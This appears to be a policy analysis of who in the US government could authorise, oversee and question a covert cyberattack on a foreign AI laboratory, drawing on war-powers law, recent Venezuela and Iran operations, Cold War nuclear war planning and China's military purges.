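The legal argument for a strike would depend heavily on calling the danger imminent. In Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, recalled that the Supreme Court recognised the president's power to repel a sudden attack in the Civil War-era Prize Cases. A strike on a laboratory that has attacked nobody does not fit that precedent. Government lawyers would have to argue either that the rival's success was itself an imminent attack, or that the strike was too small to count as war. The second argument is hard to make about a strike on a nuclear power that would probably retaliate.

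A secret cyberattack might fall outside the War Powers Resolution. In section 394, Congress affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations "short of hostilities", but did not explain where hostilities begin. If the attack shut down the data centre without killing anyone, the administration would probably not file a report under the resolution.

| Action | Who can approve it | Who in Congress hears | When |
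|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president, in a finding | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before it starts |
| Clandestine military cyber operation | The president or the defense secretary | The defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards if it meets the tests, otherwise at a quarterly briefing |
| Open strike | The president | Congress, through the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | Within 48 hours of the start |
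| Military preparation in foreign networks | The president or the defense secretary | The defence committees | At a quarterly briefing |

### Preparation before anyone has decided to attack

The last row of the table shows the weakest point in the system. Cyber Command would need access to the laboratory's computers long before an attack, and section 394 treats gaining that access as part of the military's ordinary work. The section authorises preparation of the environment and counts "associated preparatory actions" as clandestine operations. Neither of the 48-hour rules clearly applies at this stage, because the operators have not yet tried to cause an effect or used a weapon.

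The defence committees should still hear about the access at a quarterly briefing from the under secretary for policy, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If operators got into a laboratory in the first week of January, that quarter's briefing would take place at the end of March at the earliest. The committees might not notice the laboratory even then, because Cyber Command carries out about 2,000 missions a quarter at its 2025 pace, and no committee could examine each of them. A yearly report on named operations is more detailed, but it covers operations that had an effect and would probably leave out an access that nobody had used.

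The House intelligence committee complained about this kind of preparation in 2009, before Cyber Command existed. In a report that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it wrote that the Pentagon tended to use the label for secret intelligence-gathering with only "the slightest nexus" to a theoretical future operation. The intelligence committees often did not hear about these activities, and the defence committees could not be expected to supervise spying. Congress has since let the Pentagon spend up to $15 million on clandestine preparation for confidential operations, again with quarterly briefings.

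If the NSA got into the laboratory first, a different set of lawmakers would hear about it. Collecting intelligence is not covert action, so the NSA would need no finding, but the intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed of significant activities. Each agency decides which of its activities are significant, and it generally has 14 days after that decision to report one. The intelligence committees might therefore hear of the access as a source of information about Chinese AI, while the defence committees would hear of it, if at all, as a possible way to attack. The officer who runs both the NSA and Cyber Command would know about both uses from the start. Under each chamber's rules, a few members of the defence committees also sit on the intelligence committees, and they would have the best chance of realising that both uses depended on the same access.

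Secret preparations could narrow the president's choices in a crisis even if everyone obeyed the law. Operators could spend a year inside a laboratory's network beforehand, and Congress might be told only in a line or two of a briefing. When the crisis came, the president would hear that an attack was ready and that the access might soon disappear. The few lawmakers who learned of it in time would be asking whether to use the attack, months after the better question of whether to prepare it had been settled.

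Some preparations would need the president's approval earlier. In 1990 the Senate intelligence committee wrote that secretly recruiting foreigners to help with a military contingency operation was not routine support for the armed forces, and therefore needed a presidential finding. If a plan depended on an engineer inside the Chinese company, as the attack on Natanz reportedly depended on an Iranian one, the president would have to sign a finding for the recruitment, but a plan that relied only on remote access would not need this early approval. The distinction is less secure than it looks, because Congress never wrote the phrase "other-than-routine support" into the statute.

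### Approval inside the executive branch

Within these laws, each president decides how much to leave to the Pentagon. Barack Obama left it little in his 2012 directive, PPD-20, which required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, serious retaliation and serious harm to foreign relations. An attack on a Chinese laboratory would have needed his approval. Other departments also reviewed proposals. This let the CIA and the State Department object, but it led to the delays that frustrated Cyber Command during its campaign against Islamic State.

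In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced Obama's directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes NSPM-13 as delegating authority so that Cyber Command could carry out "agile offensive cyber operations". According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the memorandum let the Pentagon begin operations without first getting White House approval. The Biden administration opened a review of the memorandum.

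Nobody outside the government can say whether NSPM-13 would let a defense secretary order an attack on a Chinese AI laboratory without the president's approval. Such an order would be extraordinary, since the president would have to deal with the retaliation. The memorandum probably matters more for preparation than for attacks. Even a secretary who would never attack a laboratory without asking the president might well approve gaining access to its computers as a precaution, and the president might never hear about it.

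The second Trump administration has signalled that it wants to go further. The Record reported that Sutton told senators at her confirmation hearing that it was time to re-evaluate both NSPM-13 and the 2018 law because of faster cyberattacks and the effects of AI. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* also lists NSPM-13 among the policies officials planned to re-examine, but no new version is public.

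The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* in March 2026. It promises to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful*, a set of reactions published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this priority on pre-emptive disruption a major departure from earlier strategies. But the strategy is only a few pages long and contains no rules on who may approve which operations. An official who wanted to attack early could cite its tone but would need legal authority from elsewhere.

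Its language on foreign AI is also milder than its language on hackers. It promises to "call out and frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor and mislead their users. That promise concerns Chinese models on the world market, and an official would have to read it very broadly to cover sabotage of a model still in training.

In August 2026 Trump opened another route, for private companies. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that vetted American contractors may now carry out surveillance and attacks under federal direction. Their targets are foreign criminal groups, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, reports that the memorandum excludes hackers who work for states. It would not allow a contractor to attack a Chinese AI developer. Wiley's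 lawyers add that the government must approve each attack in writing, and they say the process closely resembles the one under NSPM-13.

### What Congress heard about Venezuela and Iran

Two operations in early 2026 show how the second Trump administration handled notice to Congress. On 3 January, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed the same day that the administration had not told Congress in advance, and Trump said he had been worried about leaks, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. House Speaker Mike Johnson, an ally of the president, said he heard at 4 a.m., hours after the assault began. ArcaMax quotes him as saying that the law required neither approval nor notice beforehand. His statement leaves out the War Powers Resolution's instruction to consult Congress whenever possible, which presidents have often interpreted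 loosely.

Congressional leaders had reason to feel misled as well as uninformed. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that two months before the raid, the administration had seemed to tell lawmakers it lacked the authority to use military force in Venezuela. Once the raid was under way, it told the Gang of Eight that the president's constitutional powers were sufficient. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, the Justice Department argued that the raid did not amount to war and that the president could authorise law enforcement abroad. The Congressional Research Service found that both chambers considered measures under the War Powers Resolution, but neither approved one.

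The military also spent a long time preparing for the raid in cyberspace. Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff told senators in late January that the staff had spent the previous six months developing a "non-kinetic effects cell" to fit tools such as cyber operations into military plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* reports that the groundwork began far in advance. Defense One (2026) lists radar, the internet and the city's power grid among the targets of cyber operations. Quarterly briefings may have covered some of this work, in which case the committees could have known that the military was preparing in Venezuelan networks but not that a raid was coming.

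The administration gave more warning before it attacked Iran on 28 February. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight earlier that week, and just before the strikes he tried to call all eight and reached seven, Semafor reports. The administration had given less notice in June 2025, when American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said members of Congress heard "after the planes were safely out", according to PolitiFact. Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* says the eight got no notice of the June strikes, whereas PolitiFact's article on Venezuela says the administration had told Republicans.

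Early notice did not give Congress control over the war. Trump sent his written report on 2 March, within the 48-hour limit, according to ABC News (2026). As the 60-day limit approached, the administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had ended the hostilities, although a naval blockade and exchanges of fire continued. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser to Obama's National Security Council, told the Brookings discussion that she found this implausible. On 19 May the Senate voted to release from committee a resolution ordering withdrawal, but a similar resolution failed in the House on a tied vote.

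The administration's choice in each case seems to have depended on how much it feared a leak. Rubio defended his silence before the Venezuelan raid by saying that notice could have endangered the mission and the troops. By February, American and Israeli preparations for a war with Iran were hard to miss, so a call to eight leaders revealed little. Secret sabotage of a Chinese laboratory would resemble the raid much more than the war, because one leak could let the laboratory's engineers shut the operators out.

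It is not publicly known whether the defence committees received a separate notice about the cyberattacks in either operation. Such notices are normally classified. Section 395 stops applying once the United States is openly in hostilities with a country, so the Pentagon may not have had to notify the committees of cyberattacks during the war with Iran. The duty to report the use of a cyber weapon has no such exception. Both rules could apply to an attack on a Chinese laboratory in peacetime, but China might already be responding by the time any lawmaker read the notice.

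## How civilian leaders can examine plans before a crisis

Staff officers have usually settled what an operation would do by the time government lawyers review the order or a committee reads the notice. Civilians who want different options have to examine the plans earlier, while there is still time to write others. The best-documented attempt concerns American nuclear war plans. Presidents and their advisers asked for plans that matched their policies for about thirty years. They mostly failed to get them until a small group of Pentagon civilians obtained the details and had years to study them.

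### The plan Kennedy inherited

In December 1960 the United States approved its first integrated nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Several commands had previously planned their own strikes, often against the same places. For the SIOP, a joint staff in Omaha, Nebraska, chose the targets for all of them. The staff worked under the general who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force of bombers and land-based missiles. It started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations, which it covered with 1,060 aiming points.

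President Kennedy heard the details on 13 September 1961. The text of his briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), lists fourteen options. All were all-out attacks, and they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare, so preparation time would largely determine which one was used. With almost no warning, 1,004 bombers and missiles would carry 1,685 weapons. With at least fourteen hours to prepare, 2,244 would carry 3,267.

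Kennedy could spare some targets in Eastern Europe, and in principle he could order his forces not to aim at cities. But the briefing warned of "grave risks" in carrying out only part of a plan "designed for execution as a whole". The planners had no quick way to rework it, and weapons held back might not survive to be used later. The planners had good reason to keep it simple, since a Soviet attack would wreck communications and complicated orders might fail. But the officers who had written the plan also judged the risks of departing from it, as Moltke had in 1914.

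In NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America*, the journalist Fred Kaplan discusses his history of nuclear planning and cites an official estimate that the attack would have killed 285 million people. The attack would have struck China even if China had no part in the war.

### What Kennedy's advisers found

That summer the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought the SIOP would be a catastrophe if fighting broke out. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) recounts that Kaysen proposed a limited first strike on the handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles. He hoped this would kill far fewer people than the SIOP and give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. His proposal was very dangerous, and it shows that civilian reviewers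 will not always be more cautious than officers. Kennedy knew of it but was more interested in avoiding nuclear war altogether.

Three days after Kaysen finished his study, an officer wrote a short profile of him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) lists his degrees and wartime service, says he had been in the job for about a month, and describes the job as presumably temporary.

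Kennedy had his own questions for General Thomas Power, the head of SAC. He asked whether he could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, whether more weapons would fall on a target that the first had already destroyed, and how vulnerable the country would be if its bombers took off on a false alarm. Taylor's covering note, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, has good advice for any reviewer. When planners object that flexibility would make an attack less effective, he wrote, a reviewer should find out whether "the reduction is so serious as practically to eliminate the option."

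Power met Kennedy the next day, but the brief surviving record has little on these questions. Power disputed an intelligence estimate that Moscow had only about twenty intercontinental missile launch pads, and recommended striking first if general war became inevitable. In October General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the SIOP as "far better than anything previously in existence" and promised more flexibility in the next version. In Burr's judgment, Lemnitzer's tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal left Kennedy with no military alternative to a massive attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was also appalled by the plan, yet the first revision under him "remained massively destructive", according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007).

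Kennedy's review had a capable critic and a president who asked precise questions, but it lacked time and staff. One economist could describe an alternative in a few weeks, but only the officers in Omaha could turn it into orders for bomber crews, and their superiors saw no need for an alternative.

### How the planners drifted from their instructions

Later presidents ordered limited options, but planners had great freedom to decide what "limited" meant. Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, learned that one such option called for firing 200 nuclear weapons at the southern Soviet Union. "Are you out of your minds?" he reportedly screamed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder*.

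The targeting staff in Omaha also wrote plans without reference to guidance from Presidents Carter and Reagan on limited strikes and on sparing cities. Burr (2020) explains in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that no civilians checked whether the plans matched the instructions, and that the distance from Washington made this problem worse. Most of the documents are still secret, so this history relies heavily on participants' memories.

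Franklin Miller, a civil servant in the Pentagon, noticed the gap because he attended SAC's briefings, where the limited options never appeared. When he and his staff examined the targets, Kaplan says, they found 500 weapons aimed at Moscow. Another 17 were for an Arctic bomber base that the Soviets could use for only a few months a year. A single missile defence site was to receive 69, and Americans learned after the Cold War that it could not have shot anything down. SAC had been using its target list to justify its arsenal, and one of its commanders told a hearing that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets.

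Reforms between 1985 and 1988 brought the plans closer to presidential guidance, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2011). A second review, from 1989 to 1991, made the large cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported at the time that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians had removed well over 1,000, perhaps more than 2,000, of about 8,500 targets. About 1,000 of those removed were in Eastern Europe, where governments had just left the Soviet bloc, so they would probably have been dropped even without the review.

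Kaplan counts weapons rather than targets, and covers a longer period. By his account, Miller's group cut the number of weapons the plan required from 12,000 to 5,888. The group questioned only how many weapons each target needed, not what the country should be able to destroy. The loss of the Eastern European targets then reduced the number to about 3,000. If Kaplan is right, just over half of the original requirement was unnecessary even under the government's own policy.

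Dick Cheney, the defense secretary who ordered the second review, explained years later in an interview quoted by The Cipher Brief, "We just added stuff over the years." He said nobody had gone back to look at the total in any one area.

### Why the later review succeeded

Miller had the raw plan, so he could count the weapons assigned to each target instead of arguing about principles. He also had a staff and several years to do the work. Cheney backed the work and made the effort to understand it, with support from Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser.

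The reviewers also had an ally among the planners. General Lee Butler, who had pushed for reform while directing strategic plans for the Joint Chiefs, took command of SAC in 1991 and promised to check every proposed target himself. A former senior officer told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review, but the Arms Control Association, reviewing Kaplan's book, credits Miller and his civilian colleagues. Both may be partly right, since civilians probably could not have forced such deep cuts on a hostile SAC, and the officers had not made them on their own in thirty years.

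The timing also helped, because the Soviet threat was fading and the Pentagon expected smaller budgets and an arms treaty. Nobody has shown that such a review would succeed when a rival seems to be getting stronger.

It did not give civilians lasting control either. SAC's successor, Strategic Command, used its expertise to limit the Clinton administration's more ambitious review in 1994, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001). Very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and fewer understood how planners turned a president's instructions into a list of targets. When reviewers leave after one success, the planners regain the advantage.

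### Who could question a plan against an AI project

Miller could discredit a target list by counting. Reviewers cannot check a claim that access to a Chinese laboratory will be gone within a month in that way, but they could check how accurate the past forecasts of the people making it were. Cyber Command and the NSA could write down, for each access they hold, the chance that it will survive the next month, and later record whether it did. If they gave a hundred accesses a 90 per cent chance each, about ten should fail. If twenty-five failed, a president would have good reason to discount the next forecast, unless a single event, such as a widely used software update, had closed many at once. The reviewers would need the forecasts and outcomes but not the names of the targets, so the checks would reveal little secret information.

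The Pentagon's civilian cyber policy office is the natural place for such a check. Like Miller, its staff work inside the department and can follow a plan as it develops. But the office helped Cyber Command design its new force, and its leader, Katie Sutton, has argued for loosening the rules on cyber operations, so it would be questioning work it had encouraged. Miller also worked for the department he was criticising, but he had full access to the details and a secretary who wanted to hear bad news, and the cyber office would need both.

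The National Security Council (NSC) staff could compare a CIA proposal, a military plan and a diplomatic offer, which few others are in a position to do. But the staff is small, and many of its members are on loan from the agencies they would have to question. Like Kaysen, a good specialist there could find the weak point in a plan but could not write a replacement alone.

Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, are better suited to checking whether officials followed the rules than to judging whether a plan is wise. They could still audit the record of forecasts or confirm that analysts' doubts reached the president. But the law lets the defense secretary block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors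 general, including the Pentagon's, without the thirty days' notice the law requires.

Congressional committees have a few staff members with the right clearances, but they mostly learn about operations from the people who run them. In April 2025, for example, the acting head of Cyber Command told senators that the 2018 rules for approving cyber operations had increased its ability to carry them out "tenfold". The hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), shows that the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, thanked him and changed the subject. Rounds did not ask in public what the number had been before, though he may have known from a closed session. The record lists four senators as present, only two of them from the nine-member subcommittee.

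Clearance rules can stop the best-informed person in any of these bodies from speaking. In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disputed how destructive an attack on the Soviet Union would be. His adviser Gerard Smith knew better but could not correct him, Burr writes, because others in the room lacked clearance for nuclear information. AI company engineers would face the same barrier. Clearing a dozen of them in advance would increase the risk of leaks but save days in a crisis.

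Even simple questions can help. In 2026, officials stopped the planned boarding of a Chinese ship once someone checked where the intelligence had come from.

### The dismissal of General Haugh

On 3 April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command for fourteen months. *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Pentagon also removed Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy at the NSA, and explained neither decision. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with no government post, wrote that both had been "disloyal to President Trump" (Quinn, 2025, *NSA, Cyber Command Chief Abruptly Fired*). Sources told CBS News that she and others around the president had played a part in Haugh's dismissal (*Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*). At least six members of the NSC staff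 lost their jobs after she visited the Oval Office.

There is a respectable argument for letting the president replace, without proof of misconduct, the general who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Because one person holds both posts, the power to replace that person is the strongest check a civilian leader has. A president who had to wait for proof would depend in the meantime on the advice of a general he distrusts.

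The known facts fit this argument poorly. Nobody has published evidence that Haugh resisted an order, hid a plan or gave bad advice. Trump did not use the firing to separate the two posts or to have outsiders examine the command's plans. The NSC staff, among the few people who could have questioned the NSA on his behalf, also lost members that week. Defense One's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command* (2025) describes the firing as seemingly part of an effort to remove officials considered insufficiently loyal.

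Some Republicans were uneasy about the dismissal. Rounds, who supports keeping the NSA and Cyber Command under one officer, told the April hearing that such leaders were scarce and that losing one "without strong justification is disappointing". Jacky Rosen, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, complained that the administration had not consulted Congress. Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that the dismissal would badly damage the agencies and their relationships with allies (Uren (2025), in *MAGA's NSA Purge Will Get Messy*).

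Lieutenant General William Hartman then led both organisations for nearly a year. During the vacancy, Cyber Command still supported the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the seizure of Maduro in January 2026 and the opening of the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026). Trump nominated Joshua Rudd instead of Hartman, and the Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who tried to block Rudd, said he was "not qualified for this job".

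The dismissal's effect on advice is harder to see. An acting chief who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to bring the president unwelcome estimates, and so does a successor who knows that Trump dismissed Haugh. No public evidence shows that Hartman or Rudd has changed an estimate for this reason. Still, the dismissal probably weakened independent advice more than it strengthened civilian control. Trump showed that he could remove the chief, but he gained no new way to check whether the chief's advice was right. Because Haugh led both the intelligence agency and the command that would carry out an attack, his dismissal also unsettled both.

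### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will then decide what the committees investigate, hire most of the staff and have the power to issue subpoenas. In 2025 Rosen could only demand an explanation of Haugh's dismissal, but a chair can summon the officials who know why he was dismissed. If the party follows its usual practice, the chairs will go to its senior committee members, who at the time of the dismissal were Jack Reed on Armed Services and Mark Warner on Intelligence. Both condemned the dismissal, and Warner asked how firing Haugh "make[s] Americans any safer" (Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman*).

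An early opportunity will come on 31 January 2027, when the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI must report. The new chairs could ask in a closed session whether anyone is planning against foreign AI projects and which civilians have read the plans. They could require a review in the next defence act, or pay for their own technical staff.

The new committee chairs will not gain the power to block operations, and Trump could veto a bill that restricted him. A subpoena for a war plan could lead to a court case that lasts much longer than any crisis. An administration that expects hostile committees to leak may also tell them less. The chairs may achieve more by asking for the record of forecasts than by demanding the plans, since the administration would find it harder to refuse a request for the forecasts.

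### What to require, and what it would cost

Rehearsals would give elected leaders practice before a crisis. The day before Kennedy's inauguration, President Eisenhower and General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the emergency satchel with its instructions for nuclear war. Eight months later, Kennedy was still asking whether he could stop an attack. In the Miller Center's *Richard B. Cheney Oral History*, Cheney says that administrations get no training in crisis management and that "the only way to learn it is to do it." He thought the 1989 invasion of Panama had prepared President Bush's team for the Gulf War a year later. When the Air Force wanted to use four stealth aircraft in Panama, Cheney questioned the plan, and the Air Force offered to send two. He later wished he had refused to send any, and resolved to question plans harder.

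A president could learn the same lesson from an exercise at much lower risk. RAND's games already give officials some practice, but the president should take part in at least one with the real staffs. Partway through, he should ask for an option that isn't in the plan and see how long the staffs take to produce it. This would take a few hours a year. The main danger is a leak, because Chinese leaders who heard that a president had rehearsed sabotage might conclude that he intended to carry it out.

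Leaders can also ask a rival team for a second estimate, though this is more expensive. Shortly before the ground attack on Iraqi forces in 1991, the CIA told President Bush that bombing had destroyed less Iraqi armour than the Pentagon claimed. The military wanted to destroy half of it before attacking. According to Cheney, the CIA used only overhead images and counted a tank as destroyed only if its turret lay about fifty feet away, while the Pentagon used several sources. Scowcroft heard both sides and accepted the Pentagon's figure. Cheney was a party to the dispute, so his account may be unfair to the CIA. But the disagreement made both teams explain how they counted, which leaders would not have learned from a single confident number, although someone like Scowcroft was needed to settle it.

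A second team should include both people who expect the danger to be smaller and people who expect it to be greater. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hardliners, known as Team B, write its own estimate of Soviet strategic aims and forces, and several of the panel's more alarming claims proved wrong.

The cost in speed depends on how fast the access is likely to disappear. Take the earlier example, with a 30 per cent chance of real danger, a 60 per cent chance that an attack works, and a loss ten times the cost of attacking. Suppose that a second team needs a week, never clears a dangerous project by mistake, and recognises a harmless one with probability *r*. If *w* is the chance of losing the access during that week, the review is worth the delay when

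0.7 × *r* > 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 × *w*.

| Chance that the access survives a month | Chance of losing it during the week | How often the team must recognise a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 13% |
| 50% | 15% | 38% |

Even a mediocre second team is therefore worth a week's delay unless the access is extremely fragile. It would be less worthwhile if the team sometimes cleared a dangerous project, or if the rival might finish within the week. The greater drawback is the risk to secrecy, since several more people would have to know about what might be the only source inside the laboratory.

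The last remedy is to require every plan to include a fully developed option to wait. American nuclear planning shows how that option can be lost. Official policy allowed a president to absorb a first Soviet attack before responding. But General Butler, quoted by Blair (2014), said that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. They had made the destruction of the most important Soviet targets depend on launching early. Planners could create the same pressure to act early against an AI project by preparing an attack that relies on a single, easily lost point of access to its systems.

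A serious option to wait would describe what the government would do over the next month or two instead of attacking. It would list the evidence intelligence agencies should look for and the finding that would reopen the decision. It would also cover how operators would seek other ways in, how companies would protect American laboratories, and what diplomats would offer China. Planners would need extra weeks in peacetime to write it, but having it would not delay a president in a crisis, and few people beyond those already involved would need to know about it.

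A staff that had prepared an attack might write this option badly. People outside the command that would carry out the attack should therefore write it, and the president should ask them to defend it in person.

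## How China, Britain, Israel and Russia arrange the same powers

An adviser who argues for waiting has to be able to disagree with the leader and keep the job. That is easier in some capitals than in others, and it may matter most in Beijing. American companies lead in AI, so China has more reason than the United States to want a rival's project stopped. For that reason, Delaney treats China as the attacker when estimating the odds.

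The questions asked about Washington also apply to these four countries: who would estimate the danger, who has access to foreign systems, who would write the plans, and who outside the chain of command could object. The public evidence is good for Britain, fair for Israel and poor for China and Russia, where outsiders rely heavily on foreign intelligence agencies and on guesses about why officials lose their posts.

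### China's two services

In April 2024 China abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had run the military's space, cyber and information work for eight years. NDU Press (2025) calls this the only reversal of one of Xi Jinping's military reforms. The old force's Network Systems Department became the Cyberspace Force, which now answers directly to the Central Military Commission (Dahm 2024, *A Disturbance in the Force*). Xi chairs the commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* compares the branches that replaced the old force to American functional commands such as Cyber Command. It suggests that the leadership wanted closer control over them, partly because of controversies involving the old force's commanders.

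China's Cyberspace Force both spies and attacks. Its duties include cyber warfare, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations, according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War's yearly report to Congress. China has thus put into one organisation much of what the United States divides between the NSA and Cyber Command, which are led by the same officer.

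The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, also spies on foreign computer networks, often through private contractors. It combines foreign intelligence with domestic counterintelligence, roughly as if the CIA and part of the FBI were one agency. Western analysts generally think it does most of China's political and economic spying while the military concentrates on military targets. If so, the ministry would be more likely than the Cyberspace Force to have a source inside an American AI company, and the Cyberspace Force would be more likely to have prepared an attack.

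That would separate the estimate from the attack better than the American arrangement does, but nobody outside China knows whether it works this way. Outsiders also don't know which agency's view of American AI would reach Xi, or whether anyone reconciles conflicting reports before he sees them. He also chairs the Central National Security Commission, which coordinates the party, the army and the government but meets in secret. Chinese AI companies could tell him whether a claim about American progress was plausible, though they have less freedom than American companies to contradict officials.

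China's Joint Staff Department, which works for the Central Military Commission, is responsible for combat planning. According to the US Department of War, Chinese planners want their staffs to use war games to show commanders the results of different courses of action. They emphasize numbers and simulation, which they believe make plans more "scientific". A war game's result depends on its assumptions, as the rigged German game of 1912 showed, and no civilian office is known to check the assumptions in Chinese games.

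China also lacks effective legislative oversight. The National People's Congress has formal authority over the state's military commission, but the party controls both, and no committee of the Congress is known to have questioned a secret operation. The party leadership provides oversight instead. Political commissars serve alongside commanders at every level and enforce loyalty to the party's decisions, but it is unclear whether they would ever question the wisdom of a plan.

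Saunders's *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* examines how much freedom Xi gives the military in its own sphere, and notes that many analyses assume a tacit bargain between party and army. The more freedom officers have had in planning, the more China would resemble Germany in 1914. Since 2023, though, Xi has made it clear that officers hold their posts only as long as he trusts them.

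### What the purges may do to frank advice

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department. In September the Communist Party's Politburo expelled both men from the party and the military. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission were still empty. One Singapore-based scholar did not expect Xi to fill them before the party congress in late 2027.

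The commission therefore consists of Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, who joined the Politburo in October. Zhang has spent his career on discipline and personnel and has not commanded operations. He also helps to run the military's discipline commission (Wu 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). An officer who wanted to warn the commission that a plan would fail would be speaking to either Xi or Zhang, whose job includes investigating officers.

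In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi had officially purged since 2022. Another 65 had missed important meetings and may have been purged too. Together these cases affected about 52 per cent of the 176 most senior posts. The Joint Staff Department was the worst affected of the commission's departments, losing its head and four deputies. The leaders of the Cyberspace Force had kept their jobs as of February. If that is still true, the people who could attack an American project are in place, but many of those who would have planned for American retaliation are gone.

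There are some signs that planning has slowed. In 2024 the Chinese military began large exercises around Taiwan three or four days after an event that angered Beijing, but in 2025 it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another. Lin and colleagues think the purges were probably responsible. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Lin acknowledges that Beijing may have delayed for political reasons.

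In the same collection, the political scientist Thomas Christensen writes that if Zhang and the others fell because they honestly doubted that the army could meet Xi's goals for 2027, their successors will have a strong incentive to pass on only good news. Xi could then go into a crisis with too much confidence in his forces. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University adds that new generals might be less able to push back if Xi became too optimistic about war.

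In Christensen's version, Xi hears that the attack is ready when it isn't. Dennis Wilder, a China specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *China’s Stunning Military Purge and What It Means for Taiwan*, thinks instead that frightened officers "won't want to propose anything" and will wait for instructions, so Xi may find that nobody has prepared an attack. Experts told the same publication that Zhang had been willing to give Xi discouraging assessments.

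In an AI crisis both could happen at once, in different offices. A Cyberspace Force commander who doubted that his unit still had access to an American laboratory would have good reason to keep quiet, since the failure would be his. An intelligence official might not want to report that American AI was far ahead, because that would reflect badly on Xi's technology policy. The official might also exaggerate the American danger if Xi already believed in it. Xi would find it hard to tell from the reports which was happening.

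In *The Danger in the Middle*, Wuthnow (2026) sees the purges' effect on the likelihood of war as uncertain, because losing experienced officers could make Xi less confident in his military, while Xi's greater power could give him more latitude to order it into combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* puts more weight on the risk of miscalculation, because Xi may receive skewed information and neither he nor Zhang Shengmin has commanded troops. Unnamed Western officials had told Bloomberg that Liu's removal in particular increased this risk.

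Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official who runs a think tank, disagrees. He told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the armed forces more cohesive and effective, and that the party's "absolute leadership" over the army has always been its fundamental principle. Corruption was widespread, and he could be right that removing corrupt officers helps. But the removals could still make military advice less candid, because an honest officer who has watched most of his superiors disappear has little reason to volunteer bad news.

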